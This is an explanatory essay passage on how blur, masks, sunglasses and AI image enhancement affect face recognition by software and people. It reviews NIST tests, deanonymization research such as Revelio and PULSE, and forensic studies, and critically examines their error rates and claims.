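In *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Revelio, a system for restoring blurred faces with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. They tested it on a blur with a window 81 pixels wide, which has a standard deviation of 12.5 pixels by their formula. Even after they retrained the *Fantômas* network on blur of this strength, it restored the faces poorly.

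A diffusion model learns by removing noise. During training, the researchers add random noise to a clear photograph, and the network has to work out what they added. Revelio's network also receives the blurred version of the photograph. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x,y_t,\gamma_t)-\epsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the blurred picture, $y_t$ the noisy one, $\gamma_t$ the noise level, $\epsilon$ the noise that the researchers added and $f_\theta$ the network's estimate of it. To restore a face, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, while the blurred picture steers the result towards a face that fits.

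Unlike the earlier systems, Revelio then uses this first restoration to search a reference database, which held 28,000 photographs in the experiments. If it finds a match, it collects that person's other photographs, trains the model further on them, and draws the face again. When the database contained other photographs of the person, Revelio correctly identified 95.9% of heavily blurred faces.

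The system doesn't need the exact strength of the blur. It estimated the width of the blur window with an average error of less than one pixel, and it could tolerate errors of up to six pixels.

Zhai and colleagues exploit diffusion models' tendency to memorise their training pictures. This would make most reconstruction tests unfair, since the model may have trained on other photographs of the person whose face it is restoring, but it is realistic for an attacker who has collected pictures from social media. It doesn't break the data processing inequality, because the model uses the blurred picture as evidence of who the person is and takes the details of their face from the collected pictures.

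The final portrait therefore cannot confirm the identification. Revelio first matches the rough restoration to a person, then trains further on that person's photographs to produce the portrait. If the match is wrong, the extra training will tend to make the portrait look more like the wrong person. A close resemblance between the portrait and the suspect's other photographs gives an investigator no new evidence, because the system used those photographs to produce the portrait.

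If nobody in the database matches, Revelio is meant to detect this and restore the face using the faces of people who look similar. The 95.9% doesn't cover such cases. Zhai and colleagues suggest that friends or relatives might still recognise the restored face, and that police could use it like a sketch of a wanted criminal. But a viewer who had never met the person could not tell which features came from the blurred picture and which came from strangers.

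## How well are people recognised when a mask or glasses cover part of the face?

Blurring weakens detail across the whole face, but a surgical mask hides the nose, mouth and chin and leaves the eyes as sharp as before. The hidden part can't be recovered by reversing the process, so recognition depends on what is still visible and on how the recogniser handles the covering.

### What a covering does to a recogniser

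A covering can cause errors at every step of recognition. The detector may miss the face because it has learned to rely on the nose and mouth. If it finds the face, the software then has to align it. ArcFace does this using five points, including the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, which a mask hides. Errors in estimating their positions shift or tilt the crop. Finally, the network computes the embedding from everything in the crop, including the mask.

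A simplified calculation shows why the last step matters. Suppose that two face embeddings $a$ and $b$ have length 1, and that a mask adds the same extra vector to any embedding, half as long and at right angles to both. The similarity score is then

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\sqrt{1+0.25}}\ \text{ with one mask,}\qquad \frac{a\cdot b+0.25}{1+0.25}\ \text{ with two.}$$

The table applies this to two photographs of one person and to photographs of two people who look alike, with a threshold of 0.55.

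| Masks | Same person | Similar strangers |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.60, accepted | 0.45, rejected |
| On one photograph | 0.54, rejected | 0.40, rejected |
| On both photographs | 0.68, accepted | 0.56, accepted |

Face recognition software can miss a true match when the person wears a mask in only one of the two photos being compared. If both faces are masked, it can accept a stranger as a match because the masks look alike. The comparison also lacks any information hidden by a mask, which makes true matches even harder to find.

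It's useful to count detection failures separately from wrong comparisons. If the software finds no face in a share $f$ of the photographs, and misses a share $m$ of the true matches in the rest, the total miss rate is

$$f+(1-f)\,m.$$

With $f=3\%$ and $m=2\%$, the total is about 4.9%, and most of it doesn't depend on how well the recogniser compares faces. An analyst can often correct a detection failure by marking the eye positions by hand, but can't correct a misleading embedding this way.

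### NIST's tests with drawn masks

NIST ran the largest tests of masked faces during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) covered 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March.

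Both reports used about a million portraits from applications for US immigration benefits and 5.2 million webcam photographs of travellers entering the country. The portraits were sharp and frontal, with a white background. The webcam photographs were worse. Some travellers had tilted heads or strong light behind them, and the eyes were only 38 pixels apart on average, but the travellers were cooperating and mostly facing the camera. Software located each traveller's features and drew a single-colour mask on the webcam photograph. The algorithms then compared the masked photograph with an unmasked portrait, as a border gate would compare a masked traveller with a visa photograph.

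The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that it would match one in 100,000 pairs of strangers without masks. The table shows how often five of the algorithms then failed to match two photographs of the same person when a light-blue mask covered the full width of the face.

| Developer and date of algorithm | No mask | Mask below the nose | Mask over part of the nose | Mask almost up to the eyes |
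|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepGlint, November 2019 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Idemia, October 2019 | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |
| Idemia, July 2020 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Dahua, August 2020 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| CyberLink, July 2020 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 13.7% | 18.1% |

The highest masks covered about 70% of the face, yet DeepGlint's algorithm matched more than 95% of the travellers. The part of the face above a mask evidently holds enough information for verification. But an algorithm's accuracy on clear faces is a poor predictor of its accuracy on masked ones. Idemia's older algorithm failed to match only 1.1% of unmasked travellers but almost two thirds of those in an ordinary mask.

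Uncovering the nose helped a great deal. For the median algorithm in the newer group, a mask worn below the nose multiplied misses by about 6, one in the usual position by 20, and one close to the eyes by 30. Ngan and colleagues included the lowest position because a border officer could ask a traveller to pull the mask down for a moment. Trying again may not help if the algorithm has a consistent problem with masks.

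The mask's shape and colour mattered too. In the newer algorithms, full-width masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones like the N95 respirator. Many algorithms did worse with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones. CyberLink's algorithm missed 13% of travellers in white masks and 43% in red masks of the same shape. The NIST researchers don't know why colour has this effect. A red mask hides as much of the face as a white one of the same shape, so the difference must come from how the algorithm processes the mask, either when it detects the face or when it computes the embedding.

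Some of the misses were detection failures. When an algorithm cannot produce an embedding from a photograph, NIST assigns a very low score, so the percentages above combine detection and matching errors. NIST also counted these failures separately, on 10,000 images of each kind of mask. Many algorithms rarely failed in this way, but a few failed on almost every image. The count leaves out some detection errors, because an algorithm that mistakes something else for a face, or misplaces the facial features, still produces an embedding.

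When only the traveller's photograph showed a mask, false matches usually became slightly rarer. When both photographs showed masks, false matches became 10 to 100 times as common for most algorithms, consistent with the simplified calculation. A threshold set to let through one stranger in 100,000 would then let through between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. This could happen at an airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate.

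### Progress since 2020

The median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower for algorithms submitted after mid-March 2020 than for earlier ones. Some developers improved much more. Idemia's miss rate for ordinary masks fell from 64.7% to 5.4% in nine months. This suggests that the company adapted its algorithm to masks, although NIST did not know how any of the algorithms were designed. But DeepGlint's algorithm, which dated from before the pandemic, was the most accurate for every type of mask in Part 6B. At that point the best results with masks were about as good as the best results without them in mid-2017.

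NIST continued the test after 2020. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by Neurotechnology, a company that took part, gives the standings in December 2023, after 263 submissions. At a false match rate of one in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020, the best algorithm missed 0.60% of masked travellers, more than four times the 0.13% missed by the best algorithm on unmasked travellers. The summary doesn't give the shape or height of the mask used for the 0.60% figure, so the improvement on DeepGlint's 2.4% is only approximate.

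These are the most recent mask figures available, and the leading algorithms have probably improved since. NIST's general verification test was still accepting new algorithms in March 2026, when Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* counted more than 350.

### Tests with real masks

Drawn masks let NIST compare millions of photographs under identical conditions, but they fit every face and have no folds, patterns or shadows. They also can't affect the camera, as a real mask might. Ngan and colleagues point out that a dark mask could make a camera with automatic exposure overexpose the skin around the eyes, and that some cameras might fail to focus on a masked face.

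The US Department of Homeland Security tested cameras as well as algorithms at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports a best result of 96% for people in masks. It also reports that the camera failed to take a usable picture in 6% of attempts without masks and 14% with them, and that the algorithm couldn't find the face in a further 1% of cases with masks. These failures would leave at most 85% of masked people to be recognised, so the 96% must either belong to a different system or exclude failed pictures. Most of the reported failures happened at the camera, which NIST's method could not have shown because it starts from usable photographs.

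Drawn masks may also be easier for algorithms to handle than real ones. In *Face masks and fake masks*, Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 60 volunteers with and without masks, and drew masks on some of the unmasked faces. Algorithms were more accurate on the drawn masks than on the real ones. NIST's error rates are therefore probably somewhat too low for real masks, even when the camera works well.

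Modern recognisers can still do very well with real masks. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) tested six algorithms on 20 pairs of front-facing photographs, with one face in each pair masked. Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed two people who looked alike. None of the algorithms was designed specifically for masks. Three of them, including the 2022 recogniser AdaFace, scored every same-person pair above every different-person pair, for an AUC of 1. Two older ones, FaceNet and VGG2, reached 0.97 and 0.96, and ArcFace reached 0.88.

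The test was too small to show how often these algorithms would make a mistake at a border. It had only ten pairs of each kind, so the AUC summarises 100 comparisons between pairs, whereas NIST ran 200 million comparisons between strangers. The researchers also chose the pairs that people found hardest, which aren't necessarily the hardest for software.

### Sunglasses and poor photographs

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested sunglasses, which NIST's mask tests did not examine. The researchers used about 15,000 photographs taken in controlled conditions at the University of Notre Dame. They used a phone app to draw dark sunglasses on each person's most recent photograph, then searched for that person in a gallery of older photographs of the same person and others. They searched for women and men in separate galleries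 of 575 people each.

The researchers also blurred the photographs or reduced them to 37 by 37 pixels, choosing levels that lowered the scores of true matches about as much as sunglasses did. The table shows how often someone else in the gallery scored higher than the right person.

| Change to the searched photograph | Women: ArcFace, AdaFace | Men: ArcFace, AdaFace |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
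| Sunglasses | 0%, 0.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Blur | 0%, 0.2% | 0%, 0% |
| Low resolution | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 3.7%, 4.5% | 0.9%, 1.6% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.7%, 3.3% | 0.7%, 0.9% |

With AdaFace, sunglasses alone caused three errors among the 575 women, while sunglasses and blur together caused 26. On a good photograph, the right person scores far above everyone else, and a search fails only when that lead is gone. Sunglasses and blur each reduced this lead by roughly 0.19, and the two together reduced it by about 0.37. Because the losses add up, the two together are more likely to eliminate the lead than either one alone.

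These error rates are low partly because the galleries were small and held an average of 11 photographs per person. A police gallery is much larger and often has only one or two photographs of the right person.

None of the software results in this section comes from real surveillance footage. NIST's travellers cooperated, the volunteers in Noyes and colleagues' test faced the camera, and Tian and colleagues imitated surveillance footage by degrading good photographs. A suspect on security video may also be looking down, moving or standing in shadow, so these tests' error rates are best read as a lower limit for police searches.

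Tian and colleagues' searches were also closed-set tests, meaning that the person was always in the gallery. In a real search, the person may not be. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) presents a method for estimating whether the person is in the gallery, and reports that it works on photographs affected by blur, low resolution, air turbulence or sunglasses. The method seems to be effective only with newer recognisers.

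### Adapting recognisers to covered faces

The most direct way to adapt a recogniser is to train it on covered faces. The network must learn to represent a person's covered and uncovered photographs similarly, so it has to ignore the covering and make better use of the visible features.

Tian and colleagues tested whether training on more photographs of people in sunglasses improves face recognition. Fewer than 4% of the photographs in WebFace4M, a standard training collection of 4 million, showed people in dark sunglasses. The researchers assembled training sets of 500,000 photographs and raised the share with sunglasses in steps from 0% to 23%. The increase reduced wrong identifications among women by 43%, and all the men were identified correctly. When the sunglasses photographs came from an image generator, the reduction for women was 57%. Accuracy on standard tests of ordinary faces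 stayed at about 95%. The percentages for women are based on a small number of errors, so the difference between 43% and 57% may be partly chance.

Someone who can't retrain the recogniser can cover the faces in the gallery instead, as Newton and colleagues did with black bars when they tested parrot recognition. When Tian and colleagues drew sunglasses on every gallery photograph, the right person regained 28% to 38% of the lead they had lost because of the sunglasses. Drawing them on only one photograph per person regained 10% to 16%. The rest was not regained because the eyes were still hidden and the drawn sunglasses were often of a different style. The researchers preferred this method to removing the sunglasses from the searched photograph, which would have meant inventing the eyes. In Todt and colleagues' test of a bar over the eyes, invented eyes misled the recognisers, which supports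 that choice.

A third approach is to give covered regions less weight. Suppose the software compares the eyes, nose and mouth separately and combines the scores $s_r$ using weights $w_r$:

$$\operatorname{sim}=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,s_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

Suppose software compares a masked photograph with another photograph of the same person and scores their similarity as 0.8 for the eyes, 0.1 for the nose and 0 for the mouth. Weighting the three regions equally gives 0.3, a score that would suggest two different people. Setting the weights of the covered regions to zero raises the score to 0.8. But a stranger with similar eyes would also score 0.8, even if their nose and mouth were different. The software therefore needs a separate match threshold for comparisons that use only part of the face.

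Ngan and colleagues outline how a system could combine ordinary face recognition with matching of the eye region alone. The software first checks each photograph for a mask. It computes two embeddings for an unmasked face, one for the whole face and one for the area around the eyes, but only the eye-region embedding for a masked face. It compares whole faces when neither person is wearing a mask, and eye regions otherwise. Because the comparison leaves out the masks, two masked strangers should not appear more alike than two unmasked ones.

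Two algorithms in the NIST test, from Idemia and Pensees, did keep an almost constant false match rate for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs. The companies have not said how they achieved this, so it isn't clear whether they used such a design.

### How well people recognise covered faces

People find it hard to match photographs of strangers even when nothing covers the face. In an experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, 79 volunteers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They were right 69% of the time when both faces were uncovered, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When one face had a drawn mask, accuracy fell to 62%, a loss of more than a third of their advantage over guessing.

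The researchers also tested a loose, square mask that hid the outline of the jaw, and photographs with the lower half cut off. Accuracy was 61% with the loose mask and 60% with the cropped photographs, neither reliably different from the result for the fitted mask. Masks may lower accuracy because viewers lack the hidden features, or because they normally perceive a face as a whole and cannot do this with half of it. Distraction is less likely to be the main cause, because cutting off the lower half should then have improved accuracy.

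Covering the eyes impairs face recognition about as much as covering the mouth and nose. Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, compared the two using photographs of people wearing real masks and sunglasses. Both reduced accuracy, with masks causing slightly more errors. Bennetts, Johnson Humphrey and colleagues (2022), in *Face masks versus sunglasses*, tested 135 people between June 2020 and July 2021 and found that the two reduced accuracy by similar amounts. They also found limited change over that period, so a year of seeing masked faces every day doesn't seem to have made people much better at recognising them.

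This is a little surprising, because psychologists often describe the eyes as the most useful part of the face for identification. The larger area that masks cover may offset this. The tests above can't be used to make the same comparison for software, because NIST drew only masks, Tian and colleagues drew only sunglasses, and they measured different kinds of error.

Masks and sunglasses make even familiar faces harder to identify. In one of the 2021 experiments, participants compared a photograph of a celebrity with an uncovered photograph of either the same person or someone who fitted the same description. They made more mistakes when the celebrity wore a mask or sunglasses. The photographs were sharp and mostly frontal, and participants could look at them for as long as they liked. Recognising a masked colleague in the street differs because height, voice and gait can help, but there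 is no second photograph for comparison.

Noyes and colleagues also tested super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. To qualify, they had to score at least 95 out of 102 on a difficult face memory test, which about 2% of people manage, and get every answer right on a matching test. Masks and sunglasses reduced their accuracy too, but as a group they did better than ordinary participants in every condition. Earlier experiments by Davis and Tamonyte tested memory for faces, in one case after a delay of at least a week. Super-recognisers again did better than others, and everyone did worst with balaclavas, which leave only the eyes visible.

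Professional training also helps. In the 2025 study, Noyes and colleagues gave the 20 pairs of masked and uncovered faces to 61 forensic facial examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 members of the public. Participants could also say that the photographs supported neither answer.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Median AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Members of the public | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% | 0.65 |
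| Facial examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 0.88 |
| Professional teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% | 0.95 |
| Six algorithms | – | – | – | 0.98 |

Examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature, which still works for the features above a mask. They also had up to eight weeks and their usual tools, while members of the public had to finish in one sitting, so skill alone doesn't explain the gap. The teams made fewer errors than individual examiners partly because they declined to answer more often. In a criminal case, declining to answer is much better than naming the wrong person. But even the teams were wrong about one pair in eleven, even though the photographs were sharp and frontal and they had plenty of time.

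## Does AI enhancement make a poor photograph easier to identify?

Most of the obscured faces in the tests so far began as good photographs that researchers had damaged in a known way. A picture from a security camera has usually lost detail to distance, movement, darkness and file compression all at once, and nobody recorded how much damage each of them did. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) writes such a picture as

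$$y=(x*k)\downarrow_s+\,n .$$

The blur $k$ smears the true scene $x$, the sensor keeps only one sample in every $s$ in each direction, and noise $n$ disturbs the remaining values. Compression then discards more detail. Engineers call restoration "blind" when $k$ and $n$ are both unknown. Blind restoration is harder than undoing a known blur because more scenes could have produced the same pixels. For example, a cheek that looks smooth may be young skin in a fairly sharp picture or wrinkled skin in a blurred one.

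The eyes in surveillance pictures are often less than 30 pixels apart. Even in the poor-quality webcam photographs that NIST used for its mask tests, the average was 38.

### Calculated pixels and invented ones

The oldest way to enlarge a small face is interpolation, which computes new pixels from the recorded ones by a fixed rule. If three new pixels are added between neighbours with values of 40 and 80, linear interpolation gives them values of 50, 60 and 70. Bicubic interpolation, the usual choice in photo software, fits a smooth curve through 16 surrounding pixels instead. The result looks soft, but everything in it comes from the photograph. Interpolation rarely helps face recognition software much, because the software already resizes each face to a standard size.

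Generative restoration uses what a model learned from the faces in its training data. CodeFormer, a widely used program, has a learned "codebook" of small visual elements, 1,024 of them in one common configuration. A network predicts from the poor photograph which sequence of elements best describes a sharp version of the face, and the program builds the face from them. If a smudge at the corner of an eye fits several elements equally well, the program chooses between them based on the rest of the face and what it learned from other people's faces, so it tends to produce a common eyelid rather than a rare one.

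*Does deep learning based super resolution help humans with face recognition* (2022) reports an experiment by Amped Software, which sells image software to investigators. More than 130 people tried to recognise celebrities from small pictures, some enlarged by neural networks and some by bicubic interpolation. The network versions looked far better, but people recognised the celebrities in them no more often overall. The company noticed that the networks sometimes replaced distinctive features, such as the peculiar shape of Tommy Lee Jones's eyes, with more standard ones.

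Enhancement can make the identity information in a picture easier for a recogniser to use, but by the data processing inequality it cannot add any. It can also do damage by inventing detail, so experiments have to show whether the gain outweighs the damage. Enhancement should do worse on this measure as the picture gets smaller. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods tend to invent faces when they enlarge a picture more than eightfold in each dimension, which turns each recorded pixel into more than 64.

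### PULSE and the picture of Barack Obama

A program from Duke University showed in 2020 how many different faces can fit one small picture. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, started from the problem that models trained to minimise pixel error produce a soft average of all the possible faces. They wanted a sharp face that was consistent with the small picture, and looked for one with StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a lifelike portrait $G(z)$. PULSE searches for a list that satisfies

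$$\lVert DS(G(z))-I_{LR}\rVert_p\le\epsilon ,$$

where $I_{LR}$ is the small picture, $DS$ shrinks a portrait to the same size, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. The program draws a face, shrinks it, compares it with the small picture, adjusts the numbers and tries again. It keeps $z$ at a fixed distance from zero, because nearly all long lists of random numbers lie close to that distance and StyleGAN draws realistic faces from them.

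According to Duke University's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (2020), PULSE could enlarge a face more than 60 times. At a factor of 64, one recorded pixel becomes 4,096. Shrinking loses information in the same way as pixelation, so a vast number of portraits can shrink to the same small image. Menon and colleagues printed several of these that look like different people. They point out that, without the original, any of them could plausibly be the source.

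In June 2020 somebody gave PULSE a small picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Small pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced faces that looked white. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) describes the argument that followed. PULSE's developers acknowledged that it produced white faces much more often than others, and thought this probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs. The artist Mario Klingemann attributed it to PULSE's search method. He used the same StyleGAN model and picture of Obama but started the search from different random points, and got more varied faces, including more that were not white.

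Both explanations could be right. Klingemann's result shows that the generator could draw darker-skinned faces that fitted the pixels. But a pale face in dim light can shrink to the same pixel values as a dark face in bright light. If nine in ten starting points lead to a pale face, a program that returns only one face will usually return a pale one.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that biased data makes systems biased, and that such bias matters more in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, objected that research sets the norms for products, and said it was astounding that PULSE had not been tested on people of colour. LeCun later acknowledged that bias has several causes.

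A less biased generator would have produced Black men's faces from Obama's picture more often, but it still could not have shown which of them was Obama's. In a Quanta Magazine article (2023), image-processing researcher Tomer Michaeli suggests that enhancement tools should show several interpretations of a poor picture. This would reveal some of the uncertainty, but not all of it, because a biased generator could return ten similar faces and make a guess look like a firm result.

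### How a diffusion model restores a face

Many newer restoration programs use diffusion models, as Revelio does. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) used Flux.1 Kontext, a general image-editing model, with a small add-on trained for faces.

An encoder first compresses the poor photograph. It divides the width and height by eight and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 65,536. Diffusion runs on these compressed numbers, called latents, which saves much computation.

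The network then works on a noisy set of latents. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once using the photograph and a written instruction, $c$, and once without them. The program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{guided}}=(1+w)\,\varepsilon(z_t,c)-w\,\varepsilon(z_t,\varnothing),\qquad w=2.8 .$$

If the estimates for one latent number are 0.22 with guidance and 0.12 without, the combined estimate is 3.8 × 0.22 − 2.8 × 0.12 = 0.50, well above both.

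Next, the program uses this estimate to predict the clean value. Suppose the noisy number is 1.0, made up of 0.6 times the clean value and 0.8 times the noise. If the estimated noise is 0.5, the predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0. Because the network's first predictions are unreliable, the program mixes this value with slightly less noise than before, say 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and runs the network again to get a new estimate. After 20 rounds, a decoder turns the latents back into pixels.

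The early rounds set the broad layout of the face, for which even a poor photograph is a good guide. The later rounds add eyelids, lips and skin texture. If the photograph lacks this detail, the result depends on the training data and random noise, so a second run can produce different eyes. Ugail and colleagues included "preserve facial identity" in their written instruction, but those words contain no information about what the person's eyes looked like.

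Developers of these systems acknowledge the problem. *Robust ID-Specific Face Restoration via Alignment Learning* (2025) says that diffusion models add detail to a restored face but leave identity uncertain, and proposes guiding them with a clear photograph of the same person. This is a sensible way to repair a family portrait, but if an investigator used a suspect's photograph as the guide, a resemblance to the suspect would be no new evidence, as with Revelio's final portraits.

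### Tests in which enhancement failed

Norman and Farid (2024), in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, tested whether enhancement preserves enough of a face's identity for forensic use. According to Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab and field environments*, they tried 12 methods for enlarging small faces or removing blur caused by movement or poor focus. Some were diffusion models and others were GANs, which, like Pix2Pix, are generators trained against a discriminator. The test pictures included real photographs and computer-generated faces, and they used ArcFace and FaceNet to recognise them. Enhancing the pictures indiscriminately did not improve recognition.

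That summary comes from the researchers' own follow-up, *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025), which also explains their method. For each photograph, they build a lineup of six pictures: another photograph of the same person and five of strangers whose embeddings are most similar to that person's. The recogniser succeeds if it ranks the same person's picture first, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. Before any enhancement, on the earlier collection of about 37,500 photographs of 7,500 people, ArcFace succeeded in 82.3% of lineups and FaceNet in 72.3%.

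The 2025 experiment used a collection of 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people. Many of the people had their heads turned, so the researchers tested two programs that redraw a face from the front. NextFace builds a three-dimensional model of the head, and CFR-GAN rotates the face and fills in the hidden parts. The researchers altered only the lineup pictures, not the photograph of the person they were looking for.

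| Treatment of the lineup pictures | ArcFace, correct | FaceNet, correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |

NextFace produced tidy, frontal faces but lowered FaceNet's accuracy almost to chance. CodeFormer recovered part of the lost accuracy, but not enough to make the treatment worthwhile.

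CFR-GAN followed by CodeFormer did better, but only on lineups that the recogniser had got wrong. It moved the right person up the ranking in 31.9% of 30,535 such lineups, which the researchers could select because they knew the correct answers. When they applied it to lineups that the recogniser had already got right, 60% of them failed. If a recogniser is right in 900 lineups out of 1,000, enhancing everything would spoil 540 of the successes and rescue only about 32 of the 100 failures, even if every move up the ranking reached first place.

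An investigator doesn't know which searches have failed, so Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict failures from the photograph. When it predicted a failure it was right 91.6% of the time, but it missed about half of the failures. Among 3,178 correctly predicted failures, enhancement moved the right person to first place in 221, or 7%. Among the 292 successful lineups that the classifier wrongly flagged, enhancement turned 31 into failures. The result is a small net gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that enhancement spoiled 60% of successful searches. At that rate, it would have spoiled about 175 of the 292 and cancelled most of the benefit.

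Two other tests from 2024 had similar results. *The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (2024) blurred 100 portraits, sharpened them with four commercial programs and compared the results with the originals using recognisers from Baidu, Ali Cloud and ArcSoft. The sharpened faces scored lower than the blurred ones. The test was rather unfavourable to enhancement, because a blur radius of at most 5 pixels on a picture 350 pixels wide leaves the main features in place, and the recognisers were comparing each blurred face with the same photograph.

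The second is closer to police work. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024) used several forensic and surveillance collections to measure how reliably a similarity score can serve as evidence. Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, $LR$: how many times more probable the score is if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. A standard measure of the quality of these ratios is

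$$C_{llr}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_j\log_2\!\left(1+LR_j\right)\right].$$

The first sum covers the $N_s$ same-person pairs and the second the $N_d$ pairs of strangers. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, scores 1. A ratio of 100 contributes a term of 0.01 if the pair is the same person and 6.7 if it isn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Enhancing the faces with CodeFormer raised the score, and the paper advises against such use. Choosing the best frames of the video and matching them with reference photographs in a similar pose worked better, without inventing any detail.

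### A study that found a large improvement

Ugail and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used two photographs of each of 3,000 people from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news pictures. They damaged one photograph in seven ways and compared it with the other using ArcFace, counting a pair as recognised if its similarity reached 75%. Diffusion enhancement raised overall accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%.

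| Damage | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Colour clipping | 85.7% | 100% |
| Photographing a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated JPEG compression | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 0% | 71.4% |

There are reasons to doubt the precision of these figures. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/21 (4.8% is one in 21, 90.5% is 19 in 21). This is very unlikely to happen by chance with 3,000 tests of each kind, so each row appears to be based on 21 tests. If so, the true rate for Gaussian blur, reported as 90.5%, could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 97%. The overall 84.5% is also the average of all eight rows, including the undamaged photographs, which were bound to do well. Without them, the average is 82.3%. The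 first column averages 31.0%, although the paper gives 29.1%.

Even with only 21 tests, a rise from one success to 19 is far too large to be luck, so something else must explain the disagreement with Norman and Farid.

### Why the results disagree

The effect of enhancement depends partly on how well the recognisers did without it. Norman and Farid's recognisers were right about most of the untreated faces, so enhancement could spoil many correct results but fix few errors. In Ugail and colleagues' test, ArcFace failed on nearly all the blurred, noisy and shrunken pictures, so enhancement could hardly make the results worse. The type of damage also suited restoration models. Developers usually train them on photographs blurred, shrunk or compressed by computer, and Ugail and colleagues applied one such operation at a time. They acknowledge that real forensic pictures combine several. Turning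 a head to the front is a different task, since the camera never recorded the far side of the face.

The two tests also define success differently. In a lineup, the right person only has to score higher than five others, whereas a fixed threshold requires a set score however low everyone else scores. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) report that ArcFace scores on good photographs averaged 0.71 for the same person and 0.04 for different people of the same sex and race, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. If "75%" meant a cosine of 0.75, about 69% of those same-person pairs would fail, which doesn't fit the perfect score on undamaged pictures. The software may have converted the cosine to a 0–100% scale, in which case 75% would correspond to 0.5.

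On that reading, a damaged face that scores 0.4 against the right person counts as a failure, although that score is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for strangers and would probably be the highest in a lineup. Results for small faces support this. When Tian and colleagues reduced faces to 37 by 37 pixels, ArcFace still ranked the right person first in galleries of 575. In Ugail and colleagues' test, it recognised nobody from shrunken faces perhaps 20 to 40 pixels wide. Some of the improvement from enhancement in that test may have come from raising scores above the threshold for a match, rather than from making people easier to tell apart.

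The false match rate, the share of comparisons between strangers wrongly accepted as matches, would settle whether enhancement makes people easier to identify. Suppose enhancement raises same-person scores from 0.40 to 0.60 and strangers' scores from 0.25 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, recognition goes from 0% to 100%, yet the gap between the right person and the strangers hasn't changed. Restoration models make faces look more typical, so a rise in strangers' scores is a serious possibility. Ugail and colleagues give no false match rate. Their 24,000 comparisons are exactly 3,000 people times eight conditions, which leaves none for pairs of strangers. They report a precision (the share of accepted matches that were correct) of 98.1%, but without strangers in the test it would have to be 100%.

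I would not read the 84.5% as a forecast for police searches.

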